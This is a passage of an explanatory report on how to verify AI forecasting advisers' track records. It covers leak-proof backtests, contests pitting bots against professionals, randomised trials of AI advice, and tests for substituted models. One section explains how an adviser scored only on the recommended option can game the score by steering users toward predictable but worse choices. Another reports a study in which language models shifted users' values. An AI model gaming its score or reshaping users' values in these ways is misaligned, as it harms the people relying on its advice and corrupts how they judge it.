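*HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) tries to stop leaks from search by replacing the live web with a fixed archive. The archive holds about 18.3 million posts and comments from 20 Reddit forums, in monthly copies from January 2024 to January 2026. The test questions are Polymarket questions that have since resolved. Each has its own cutoff, either the day before the market closed or the last day of the archive, whichever came first. When a model searches or opens a discussion, the database returns only text written before the cutoff. The model can't change this rule, and later edits to Reddit posts don't alter the archive.

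Ye and colleagues ran nine open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) on 216 questions, five times each, with and without the archive. Only three models clearly beat the score of 0.25 that comes from always saying 50% when they lacked the archive, compared with six when they had it. The best result came from Qwen3-32B, whose score improved from 0.234 to 0.179 with the archive. One model got much worse, from 0.256 to 0.318, perhaps because its long chains of reasoning left too little room for the evidence.

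The archive helped most with questions about sports and awards, and did the most harm on those about entertainment. Most of the entertainment questions asked whether a certain song would be number one that week, and the answer was nearly always no. The models tended to predict no without the archive, but with it they treated fans' excitement about a song as evidence that it would reach number one. An adviser that reads trade gossip about suppliers could make the same mistake.

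The design still lets later information influence the test in several ways, most seriously through the choice of questions. For each candidate question, a language model that knew the outcome searched the archive for evidence on both sides, and Ye and colleagues kept only questions with strong evidence. This probably favoured questions on which Reddit posts had pointed to the right answer, so the results may exaggerate how much searching helps. Ye and colleagues also balanced the numbers of yes and no outcomes, although 83% of the resolved yes/no questions had ended in no.

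The archive doesn't control what a model learned in training either. Ye and colleagues write in their summary that the method closes both the search leak and the training leak, but they acknowledge later in the paper that it deals only with search. They avoided the training leak by testing only models older than the events. Testing newer models will require newer questions, and the archive will have to be extended to later months, or the models will have to forecast from increasingly old news.

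The archive's popularity filter may cause a smaller leak. It keeps only posts with a score of at least 5 and at least three comments. A post written an hour before the cutoff probably got most of its votes and comments afterwards, so its presence in the archive suggests that people later found it interesting.

### What a commitment in advance adds

If the adviser commits on Monday to a forecast about Friday's delivery, neither its search results nor its training data can include Friday's news, because that news doesn't exist yet. The purchasing manager therefore doesn't have to trust the vendor's search filter or stated training cutoff. If the list of questions was also fixed on Monday, nobody can choose a question because of how it turned out.

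A timestamp added to a backtest does not prove that the forecasts were made before the outcomes were known. If a vendor waits until December 2026 to hash its "forecasts" for January 2025, the timestamp shows only that they existed by December 2026.

A commitment can still show that a backtested model wasn't trained on the outcomes. Suppose the vendor timestamps a hash of the model's files in March and runs that model in June on April's deliveries. Anyone who later gets the files can confirm that the model is the one from March, so its training data can't include April's outcomes. But the model's search results might include them, and the vendor could run the test ten times and report only the best run. Ruling out both problems requires forecasts committed in advance and a complete record of them.

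### Bots against professionals at Metaculus

The longest series of live comparisons is FutureEval, in which Metaculus has set a team of AI bots against a team of professional forecasters six times since the summer of 2024. In spring 2026, 173 bots entered, and 297 of their questions counted toward the results. A typical question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus chose ten professionals for their past accuracy on its site, and they answered 99 of the same questions. The professionals had three days for each question, and the bots forecast in the last hour and a half without seeing the professionals' answers.

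Metaculus combines each team's forecasts into one. For yes/no questions, it takes the median. If the bots gave probability b to what happened and the professionals gave it p, the bots' score is 100 × ln(b/p). Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
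| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the summer score. The score's interval is calculated from the paper's p-value of 0.935, which means that if the two teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points about 93.5% of the time.

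A score of −20 is like giving 49% to an event that happened when the professionals gave it 60%, and a score of −0.26 is like giving it 59.8%. The bots have clearly improved since mid-2025, but the summer result doesn't prove that the teams are equal. Its interval runs from the equivalent of 56% to 64%, so either team could still be meaningfully better.

The bot team consists of the ten best bots, which Metaculus may have picked for their luck. In spring, it ranked the bots only on questions that the professionals hadn't answered, then tested the top ten on the 99 questions that the professionals had answered. Luck in the ranking therefore didn't carry over to the test, so the comparison is fair, apart from any events that affected both sets of questions. Metaculus has selected the team this way since early 2025. However, the ranking and the test covered the same months, so nobody could have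 identified the team in January and followed its advice.

The result is also for a team of ten strong bots, and a typical bot is much worse. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in summer. When he ranked bots and professionals individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot. Professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring.

FutureEval does well on the manager's first three questions, because the forecasts come before the outcomes, the organiser sets the forecasting questions, and the professionals are a demanding baseline. It does less well on whether the same system made all the forecasts, because developers may change their bots during the season. A bot's scores for January and April may therefore come from different models.

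### The Metaculus Cup

People and bots compete against each other in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest with about fifty questions a season. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August a bot called laertes led the summer Cup and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen, but a year earlier he had written that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. An AI system won the Cup for the first time that summer, and another came second, according to the news agency AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026).

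Fifty questions are too few to show who is best. The standard error of an edge is about 0.021 after 50 forecasts, compared with about 0.008 after 350. At 50, it is larger than the superforecasters' measured edge over the market. The Cup is better evidence about bots as a group. One bot near the top could be lucky, but five in the top ten would be hard to explain if bots were still much worse than good human forecasters.

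A rank in the Cup can also sound better than it is. Metaculus entered a simple bot built on Claude 4.5 Sonnet in the spring Cup, and it ranked 33rd against 1,130 people, in the top 3%. It also ranked 33rd against the 54 people who had forecast more than three-quarters of the questions, which put it in the bottom half. A vendor could truthfully advertise the top 3% result, so a buyer should ask how many of the other entrants forecast most of the questions.

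### ForecastBench

ForecastBench, which Ezra Karger and colleagues introduced in 2024, has many more questions, some from prediction markets and similar sites and the rest generated from statistics. AI forecasters have improved steadily on it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports a Brier score of 0.117 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, and 0.102 for a preview of Grok 4.20 a year later. The superforecasters were still 0.017 ahead, and the institute expected AI to catch up around November 2026.

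In July the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The paper names a system from the company Cassi AI as the best, with others from xAI and Google DeepMind close behind. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI had done before.

"Parity" here means the Forecasting Research Institute couldn't rule out equal accuracy. The one-sided p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, so there is little sign that it is worse than the superforecasters. For the xAI and DeepMind systems, the values were between 0.14 and 0.16. A system equal to the superforecasters would look at least that much worse only about one time in seven, so these results lean slightly against parity. The institute warns that its indirect comparison with the superforecasters' 2024 answers grows less reliable over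 time, and it planned a new round with them for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that some of the market questions are statistical, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup or whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment argues that its clients ask about newer kinds of problem, with less data. The distinction is real, but it favours AI in the hospitals' case, because a supplier's weekly deliveries are much more like a series of temperatures than a new diplomatic crisis.

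A forecaster can also match the superforecasters without beating the market. Dominus counted 527 forecasters on ForecastBench by 11 August 2026. Among those with enough resolved market questions to test, 442 scored worse than the market price they were given with each question. None beat it after correcting for the number of tests, though Cassi's May system and the superforecasters came close. That correction is too strict for someone who chose Cassi's system in advance.

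ForecastBench shows when each system forecast and how many others took part, so a reader can allow for luck. Its overall scores are a weaker guide to a system's skill on subjects that few of its questions cover. Paleka and colleagues report that, in an early count, 3,220 of its 6,402 questions came from a single database of armed conflicts, and all of those used one of two templates. Someone who wants advice on company mergers would do better to look at the scores for similar questions, if there are enough of them.

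### Prediction Arena

In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave each of six AI models $10,000 in real money to trade on the prediction market Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received the latest prices and a list of its holdings, and could search the web before deciding whether to trade. It could put at most 15% of its account into any one market.

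All six models lost money on Kalshi, between 16.0% and 30.8%. Their average loss on Polymarket was 1.1%, but that figure covers only the four weeks from 9 February, and there the models could search the whole site for bets instead of choosing from a fixed list. The difference is therefore weak evidence that they forecast better on one market than on the other.

Zhang and colleagues argue that profit is a stricter test than accuracy, because a trader has to be right where the crowd is wrong. But profit also depends on trading costs. A model that buys a contract at 62 cents and can immediately sell it for only 60 has lost about 3%, even if its forecast was sound. A model that trades often can therefore lose money even if its forecasts are as good as the market's. The losses on Kalshi show that any informational advantage the models had was too small to cover their costs and mistakes.

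Other figures from the test are easy to misread. An early version of Grok 4.20 won 71.4% of its settled bets on Polymarket, the highest rate in the test, but whether that is profitable depends on the prices it paid. If a winning contract pays a dollar, that win rate would earn a large profit at 50 cents per contract and lose money at 80 cents. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.02% on Polymarket, but with simulated money and over three days.

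Prediction Arena identifies the systems it tests more precisely than the contests do. It names the exact version of each model and gives all of them the same instructions and tools. The exchange records every trade before the outcome, and the results include all six accounts. But it ranks the models by the value of their accounts, not by the accuracy of their forecasts.

### From one season to the next

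Past results can help a buyer choose an adviser only if good forecasters tend to stay good. The 2026 results suggest that they do, at least for a few months. Three of the five leaders of the summer Cup on 20 August were bots that had done well in FutureEval in spring. There, manticAI had finished fourth of 173 bots, cassi had finished sixth, and laertes had made the team of ten. The two contests use different questions, so luck on one set can't explain success on the other. However, this comparison starts with the summer's leaders, so it leaves out any spring leaders that did badly in summer.

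The spring season allows a cleaner check, because Metaculus picked the bot team using one set of questions and tested it on another. Six of the team's ten bots were also among the ten best bots on the 99 questions that the professionals answered. If the rankings had been pure luck, the expected overlap would have been 10 × 10 ÷ 173, or about 0.6. Part of the overlap may arise because Metaculus ranks bots by total score, which gives bots that answer every question an advantage on both sets.

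The order within the leading group means much less. The top ten bots in spring had average scores between 13.2 and 18.9, but the 95% intervals were about 8.5 points wide, so Metaculus couldn't clearly separate any of them. On the 99 shared questions, manticAI came only ninth among the bots. A buyer who chose the fourth-placed bot over the eighth because of that table would be relying mostly on noise.

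A system's high rank can also fall because other systems improve. Metaculus runs its own bots with almost the same simple prompt each season. Its bot built on OpenAI's o3 came second of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 but was outside the top 20 by spring 2026, though its forecasts may not have got any worse. In Prediction Arena, the early version of Grok 4.20 performed best in an earlier phase, then lost at least 16% on Kalshi, as the other models did.

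A recent record can therefore help the purchasing manager shortlist advisers, but not identify the best one. She should check again after a few months.

### What companies say about their own systems

In July 2026, founders of AI forecasting companies told Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, that their systems had made gains by trading. He thought readers might reasonably be sceptical of these claims, but added that a few top superforecasters were no longer confident of beating the bots.

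Trading gains could be good evidence, because an exchange timestamps every trade and a trader can't alter the exchange's records. But a founder who only states the gain answers none of the manager's five questions. The manager would need the full account history to see when the trades took place, and a list of the company's other accounts to see whether any were left out. She would also need to know how much risk the system took, whether the company still uses it, and whether it has any skill outside the markets it traded.

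Selective reporting is a problem here even if every founder is honest. If Prediction Arena's accounts had belonged to separate companies, the one with Gemini 3.1 Pro's account could have told a journalist about its 6% gain, while the six companies whose accounts lost money on Kalshi would have had no reason to publicize their results.

An in-house accuracy test has the same weakness, since the company chooses the questions and decides whether to publish the result. A buyer can give the test more weight if the company also enters public contests. Mantic, for example, enters manticAI in both FutureEval and the Metaculus Cup, so anyone can compare what the company reports with results it didn't grade. Nobody runs such a contest for glove deliveries, so the hospitals have to set their vendor's questions themselves.

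## Scoring recommendations when the alternative was never tried

The delivery scores so far rest on the assumption that the hospitals left every order with its original supplier. Once the purchasing manager moves the glove order, she can't find out whether the old supplier would have delivered it. If no hospital then runs short, the log looks the same whether the adviser prevented a shortage or cost her $3,000 unnecessarily.

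She can't score the 30% forecast either. The log entry is void if the hospitals cancel the order, and she cancels the orders with the highest forecasts. If she had moved the 40 orders rated at 40% in the earlier table of 200 deliveries, she could have scored only the 160 forecasts of 5%, which have no resolving power.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes the selective labels problem, in which a person's decision also determines which outcomes anyone can observe. In the paper's example, if a judge requires cash bail from someone under arrest, nobody learns whether that person would have committed a crime if released without it.

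### Users who follow only the advice they believe

If the manager compares the switches she made with the ones she declined, her reasons for choosing which advice to follow affect the comparison. For example, the adviser might recommend 100 switches, and she might make only the 50 that seem plausible to her.

| What she knew | Orders | Shortage risk if she stays | Shortage risk if she switches | What she did | Shortages |
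|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She had also heard of trouble | 50 | 40% | 10% | Switched | 5 |
| She saw no reason to worry | 50 | 10% | 4% | Stayed | 5 |

The switches she made prevented 15 shortages, and the ones she declined would have prevented three more. The advice looks worthless when the two groups are compared, because each had five shortages. The bias can also make the adviser look better than it is. If she declines to switch mainly during national shortages, when every alternative is expensive, the orders she left alone will do badly for reasons unrelated to her decision.

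Users don't reliably filter out bad advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covers 1,469 patient records from Kenyan clinics where a language model commented on clinicians' notes. The clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of cases. But reviewers found harmful recommendations in 115 cases, and 67 of those recommendations reached the final notes. A log therefore needs to record every recommendation, including those the user ignored, and what the user did.

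### A forecast for each option

The easiest remedy, and the weakest, is for the adviser to give a forecast for each option and for the manager to score the forecast for the option she chose. On Monday, the adviser might log a 30% risk of a glove shortage if the hospitals stay and a 5% risk if they switch. If she switches, she can score only the 5%. After many weeks she will know whether switches go as well as the adviser predicts, but not whether the 30% that led her to switch was right. If she always follows the advice, an adviser could double every "stay" risk without hurting its score.

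A forecast for an option can also be accurate and still mislead her if it reflects how things usually turn out when she chooses that option, rather than what choosing it would cause this time. Perhaps only 5% of the orders she leaves alone end in a shortage, because she leaves them alone only when she has heard nothing worrying. The risk isn't necessarily 5% if she leaves this week's order alone despite rumours of a strike.

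Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, argues that nobody can write rules for a conditional prediction market that express the causal claim people probably intend. He suggests asking an AI forecaster for the causal claim directly, although there is no ironclad way to grade its answer. Such an answer may help someone who already trusts the forecaster, but it adds nothing to the track record.

Sometimes a proxy can stand in for the missing outcome. The glove supplier has other customers, and if it delivered to them on Friday, it would probably have delivered to the hospitals too. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes scoring experts on such observable proxies, so that their scores don't depend on which option the decision maker picks. But a proxy can mislead. The supplier may have delivered to its other customers only because the hospitals'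 cancellation freed 400 cartons.

### Comparing similar cases

The manager gets stronger evidence by comparing each order she moved with similar orders she left with the original supplier. The best match would be an order from another hospital group that kept the same glove supplier in the same week. Within her own log, she can match orders by product, season and the adviser's forecast of the risk of staying with the supplier.

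This works only if, among matched orders, the decision to switch was unrelated to the remaining risk of a shortage. Matching on the logged forecast accounts for much of what the adviser knew, but not for information the manager never logged, such as a phone call about a drivers' strike. Ben-Michael and colleagues' method also works on records of ordinary decisions, but only with this extra assumption. If the assumption is false, collecting more orders doesn't help, because the average converges to the wrong number.

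### Holding back a few switches at random

The manager can avoid the assumption by leaving some decisions to chance. Whenever the adviser recommends a switch, she uses a random draw to decide, with an 80% chance of following the advice and a 20% chance of staying. After 100 recommendations, her results are as follows.

| | Orders | Shortages | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched | 80 | 5 | 6.25% |
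| Held back at random | 20 | 4 | 20% |

Only luck separates the two groups of orders at the start, so the difference of 13.75 percentage points is a fair estimate of what switching achieved. Its standard error is

```
√(0.0625 × 0.9375 / 80  +  0.20 × 0.80 / 20)  ≈  0.093
```

or about 9 points. The 95% interval runs from about −5 to +32 points, so the advice might even have done slight harm. More than nine-tenths of the variance comes from the 20 orders she held back. If the true benefit is about 14 points, she needs roughly 290 recommendations for the test that earlier required 350 forecasts. Holding back half the switches would cut that to about 140, but at the price of more shortages.

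She will probably want to take less risk with saline than with paper towels, so suppose she holds back 10% of the switches for critical supplies and 50% for routine ones.

| | Switched | Shortages | Held back | Shortages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical supplies | 90 | 9 | 10 | 3 |
| Routine supplies | 50 | 2 | 50 | 5 |

Pooling the rows gives a shortage rate of 8 in 60 for orders she held back and 11 in 140 for those she moved, a benefit of only 5.5 points. This estimate is too low because most of the held-back orders were routine and low-risk anyway.

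Inverse-probability weighting corrects the mismatch by weighting each order by one divided by the probability of the option it was assigned in the draw. A critical order had a 10% chance of staying, so each one that stayed counts as ten. A routine order had a 50% chance, so each one counts as two. The orders that stayed therefore represent 3 × 10 + 5 × 2 = 40 shortages among all 200 orders, or 20%. The orders that switched represent 9 ÷ 0.9 + 2 ÷ 0.5 = 14 shortages, or 7%. The estimated benefit of switching is 13 percentage points. Large weights also make the estimate more sensitive to chance. One more shortage among the ten critical orders that stayed would have raised it by five points.

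The log also needs to record the probability of following the advice and the result of the draw. The vendor has to commit to its recommendation before the draw, so that it can't save its best work for the orders where its advice will be followed. If the manager sometimes overrides the draw, she should still group the orders by the result of the draw, because grouping them by what she did would let her judgement affect the comparison again.

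The manager estimates that holding back those 20 orders at random caused about three extra shortages. She may reasonably refuse to randomise saline orders, but then she cannot measure how good the advice on saline is, whatever weighting she uses. Randomising makes more sense for orders where a shortage would be only a nuisance and the adviser rates the two options nearly equal, although an estimate from those orders may not apply to the urgent ones.

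### Randomising who sees the advice

When a person must make the final decision, a tester can randomise whether that person sees the advice, without requiring anyone to act against their own judgement. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that the tester can then work out how many mistakes the advice prevents, even though half of the possible mistakes cannot be observed.

Suppose the manager handles 500 orders without the adviser and 500 with it, assigned at random.

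| | Stayed, supplier delivered | Stayed, supplier missed | Switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without advice | 400 | 40 | 60 |
| With advice | 410 | 20 | 70 |

The advice reduced the number of times she stayed with a supplier that missed from 40 to 20. We can't observe how often she left a supplier that would have delivered, but we can estimate how much the advice reduced that number. Because chance made the two groups alike, they contain about the same number of suppliers that would have delivered. If she correctly stayed with ten more of them when she had the advice, she must have needlessly left about ten fewer. The advice therefore prevented about 30 mistakes in 500 orders, although nobody knows how many needless switches either group contained.

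The method assumes that the advice affects the outcome only through her decision. This assumption fails if she warns the glove supplier that an AI system has flagged it and the supplier responds by sending an extra truck.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to about 1,900 bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge saw a risk score's recommendation in a random half of them. The score uses the person's age and eight factors from their criminal history. Seeing the recommendation increased how often the judge agreed with it from 70% to 75% of cases, but didn't change the rate of mistakes. Following the score automatically would have led to worse decisions than the judge's, mainly by requiring cash bail from people who would have caused no trouble. Counting how often judges accepted the recommendation would not have shown this.

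### Scores that reward steering

Another weakness of scoring only the option taken is that the adviser influences the choice. In the decision markets that the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999, traders forecast the result of each option, the decision maker picks one, and the forecasts for the others become void. Othman and Sandholm later noticed that a trader in such a market could profit by lying about their forecast.

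*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example of a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market forecast is a 2/3 chance of a profit for solar and a 2/5 chance for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3. Scores reward traders for improving on the previous forecast.

- If the trader is honest, the company chooses wind. The trader didn't improve the wind forecast, and the solar forecast is void, so the expected reward is zero.
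- If the trader claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar. The trader then earns an expected 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast, and the company has taken the worse option.

Under the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, forecasters expect to score best by reporting their true beliefs, provided that the forecast doesn't affect which outcome people observe. Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can make honest reporting the single best strategy only if every option has some chance of being chosen. If two traders disagree only about an option that will never be chosen, they expect the same score from any given forecast, so no scoring rule can make each of them prefer to report their own belief.

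They propose dividing each score by the probability of the option taken, which is inverse-probability weighting again. If the company chooses solar with 5% probability, it multiplies solar scores by 20. Correcting the solar forecast is then worth 2/9 on average, however unlikely the company is to choose solar, and lying about wind loses the trader 0.32. The company can make the chance of taking the worse option as small as it likes, but at 1% it would have to multiply some scores by 100, and it must really take that option if it is drawn.

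An adviser that makes recommendations can exploit the same weakness without any market. Suppose the glove supplier is certain to miss its delivery because its drivers are on strike, while the replacement has an 80% chance of delivering. An adviser that recommends staying and forecasts a 100% chance of a miss gets a perfect Brier score of 0. One that recommends switching and forecasts a 20% chance of a miss can expect a score of 0.16, which is worse. Oesterheld and Conitzer use a similar case in *Decision Scoring Rules* to show that scoring forecasts of the recommended option rewards predictable results over good ones. A developer that trains or selects its advisers on such a score could unintentionally get this behaviour.

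Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, apart from degenerate cases, the scores that avoid this problem all amount to giving or selling the adviser shares in the user's results. The hospitals could have the vendor pay 2% of what they spend on shortages and switches. With a 30% risk of a $20,000 shortage, staying with the current supplier would cost the vendor $120 on average, while a $3,000 switch to a reliable supplier would cost it $60. The vendor gains by recommending the cheaper option, and the manager can follow the recommendation every time.

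A share gives the vendor a reason to advise well but doesn't measure how much the advice helped, since the hospitals still don't see the costs of the other option. The share also has to outweigh the vendor's other interests, such as part ownership of the glove supplier. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules for experts who care which decision the user makes. As Chen and colleagues explain, these rules compensate the expert for losing a preferred option, so the hospitals would need some idea of how much the vendor stood to lose.

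### Advice that depends on the user's values

Sharing out a result requires first deciding what it is worth. In the manager's random test, a switch prevented 0.1375 shortages on average. At $20,000 per shortage, that saves $2,750, slightly less than the $3,000 cost of switching. A hospital group that loses $50,000 per shortage would come out $3,875 ahead. A log should therefore record shortages and costs instead of a verdict of "good" or "bad", so each reader can apply their own values.

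Personal advice has no such price list, and asking users afterwards whether they are satisfied isn't a safe substitute. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) found that talking with language models temporarily shifted people's priorities toward more personal concerns. The advice participants then wrote resembled the messages they had received from the model. An adviser that shifts its users' values this way also changes the standard they judge it by. Users can guard against this by writing down what matters to them before asking for advice.

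Some good advice also falls outside the options the log compares. Forethought wanted AI advisers to question how the user was approaching a decision, for instance by asking whether to involve more people or consider other options. If the adviser suggests that the hospitals keep two more weeks of gloves in stock, it gets no credit under a score that covers only "stay or switch".

### Trials that measured outcomes

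Several research teams have given AI advice to randomly chosen people and measured what happened to them. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues studied 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later reported following its advice. Their well-being improved no more than that of people who chatted with it casually. A vendor therefore can't show that its advice helps users just by reporting how many follow it.

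An average can also hide opposite effects. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave randomly chosen Kenyan business owners an assistant built on GPT-4 and measured their revenues and profits. They found no clear effect on average, but owners who had been doing well gained about 15%, while those doing badly lost about 8%. The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but differed in which advice they picked and how they carried it out. A record that a vendor earned with expert purchasing managers may therefore be weak evidence of what a beginner would achieve.

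The largest of these trials took place in 16 Kenyan clinics between April and July 2025. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised 103 clinicians, who saw 9,691 patients. For 52 of the clinicians, GPT-4o read their notes as they typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal with its advice. The team randomised clinicians instead of patients because a clinician who learned something from the advice would also use it on the next patient. Randomising clinicians made the patients' results less independent, so the team planned for 9,000 patients, expecting them to provide as much information as 6,000 independent ones.

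The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis. It happened to 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. But the groups had different mixes of clinics. One clinic, for example, contributed 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the other. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, with a 95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. That is about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, though the data are compatible with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

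The difference was much clearer to expert reviewers, who were more likely to approve the diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians who had the AI. They also rated 918 of 1,000 pieces of red-signal advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, so a vendor could truthfully have advertised a figure of 92%. Clinicians fully followed only 195 of the 1,000 and ignored 232, and the reviewers considered just 284 of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice justified. Better plans may eventually lead to better health, but the trial couldn't confirm this in two weeks with so few failures.

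Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%. They decided not to extend it to detect a modest change in deaths or hospital admissions, which would have taken more than 100,000 patients. The results appeared in June 2026 and cover a version of GPT-4o from May 2025, used with one set of instructions in one private network of clinics. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer models to do better, but a clinic that installs one can't count this trial as part of the new model's record.

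## Tying the record to the system that gives the advice

The manager's fourth question was whether the hospitals would be using the same system that earned the record. A signature can't confirm this, because it shows who submitted a forecast but not which model produced it. In Foresight Arena, for example, scores build up under an agent's key, and Nechepurenko and Shuvalov supply a ready-made agent whose owner can change the model by editing one setting. The owner could also sell the key along with its record.

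### What can change behind one name

| Part of the adviser | A change the manager wouldn't see |
|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers a model learns in training | The vendor stores them less precisely to save memory |
| Scaffold and prompts | A new instruction discourages forecasts above 50% |
| Search tools and data | The vendor cancels a costly shipping feed |
| Computing budget | The model makes one attempt per forecast instead of ten |
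| Routing | Requests at busy times go to a smaller model |
| Human editing | An employee stops correcting odd-looking forecasts before they enter the log |

Human editing of forecasts can make a vendor's record better than its product. An analyst can easily check 50 forecasts a week during a trial with one customer, but probably can't check every forecast once the vendor has 400 customers.

A system often changes while its name stays the same. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found in *Silent Updates* that the name "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. A dated version name is safer because, as Paleka and colleagues note, most developers don't change a version's weights after release. But the developer can still change the instructions around the model, and these can give a forecaster new knowledge. The standing instructions for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly mentioned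 Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's training data ended in November 2024. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's chatbot Grok ran on X with altered instructions. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third.

Outsiders can seldom tell which version of a model a published test result describes. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine AI developers. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but only one named the exact version it had safety-tested, and none let outsiders verify that customers were getting the version it had tested. For example, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 lists results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while customers request "gpt-5-2025-08-07". A forecasting score credited to "GPT-5" also leaves it unclear which version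 made the forecasts.

### Tests for substituted models

The hospitals' vendor may well rent its model from a developer or a reseller, which could deceive the vendor about which model is running. A reseller can make more money by charging for a large model and running a small one.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced a statistical test of whether a service runs the model it claims to. The tester sends about 25 prompts, roughly ten times each, to both the service and a trusted copy of the model, then compares the answers position by position. If answers from different sources differ more than answers from the same source do, the service is probably running something else. Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than $1 each, and 11 failed. A failure doesn't prove fraud, because compressed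 weights or faulty settings can also cause one.

Later studies looked at less official sellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 model offerings from three resellers that serve countries where the developers don't sell. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, which identifies a model from its answers to selected questions. Two services sold as "GPT-5" gave answers resembling those of GLM-4, a small open model. But four of the 11 failures looked like a larger or newer model than the customer had ordered. A reseller would gain nothing by cheating in that way, so some failures may be errors or careless routing.

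Passing the fingerprint test didn't guarantee quality either. The test correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers, yet the model got only about 37% of US medical exam questions right through them, compared with 84% through Google's own service. The study couldn't establish why.

Some sellers may substitute another model only part of the time. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tested nine gateways that sold access to GPT-5. The share of answers that their classifier attributed to GPT-5 ranged from 13% to 97%, compared with 97% for OpenAI's own service. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test to detect sellers that replace only one answer in ten. Using 200 requests, which cost less than $0.16, the test detected these sellers at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16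 settings.

The previous release of the same model was the hardest substitute to detect. In one setting, the test detected it at most 7% of the time, even when it supplied a quarter of the answers. A vendor that kept some customers on the previous release without telling them would be similarly hard to catch.

The *API-TAIL* test also needs the claimed model's weights, which outsiders don't have for GPT-6 or Claude. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that needs only a trusted service to compare with. It repeatedly asks a model to pick a letter, number or colour, and compares how often the model makes each choice. An audit of 250 requests costs less than five cents. But the test can report a mismatch when only the settings differ, and it can't tell a new model from an added search tool. A seller can also recognise test questions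 and send only those to the real model, an attack that *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls benchmark evasion.

Regular checks can show when a service changes. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 model services every hour for more than four months and recorded each model's probabilities for the first word or word fragment of its reply. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 services, and none at the 19 run by OpenAI. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly checks costs $0.14. Only 23% of the services they could reach on a large marketplace return these probabilities, but *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a way to monitor services using only the text of their answers.

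The purchasing manager sees only finished forecasts, so she can't run most of these tests on the underlying model. But she can send the adviser the same 20 invented deliveries every month, with all the data included, and see whether its forecasts change.

### Publishing a hash of the system

The vendor can identify its adviser more precisely than by name. It makes a manifest, a file listing the hashes of the weights, the scaffold's code, the prompts, the settings and the version of each tool. It then publishes the manifest's hash and includes it in every log entry. If an engineer edits a prompt, later entries will have a different hash.

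A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes. An ordinary server can hash that in a few minutes, and each version needs to be hashed only once. The vendor can keep the files secret and show them only to an auditor.

The manifest proves that the vendor had settled on certain files by a certain date, but not that those files produced the 30% forecast for gloves. A vendor that rents its model can't hash the weights, so it has to log whatever version name the developer's service returns. Replicate, which runs models for other companies, instead identifies each version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall found no other company in their sample that did this.

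### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors can provide signed evidence of which software they are running, a process called attestation.

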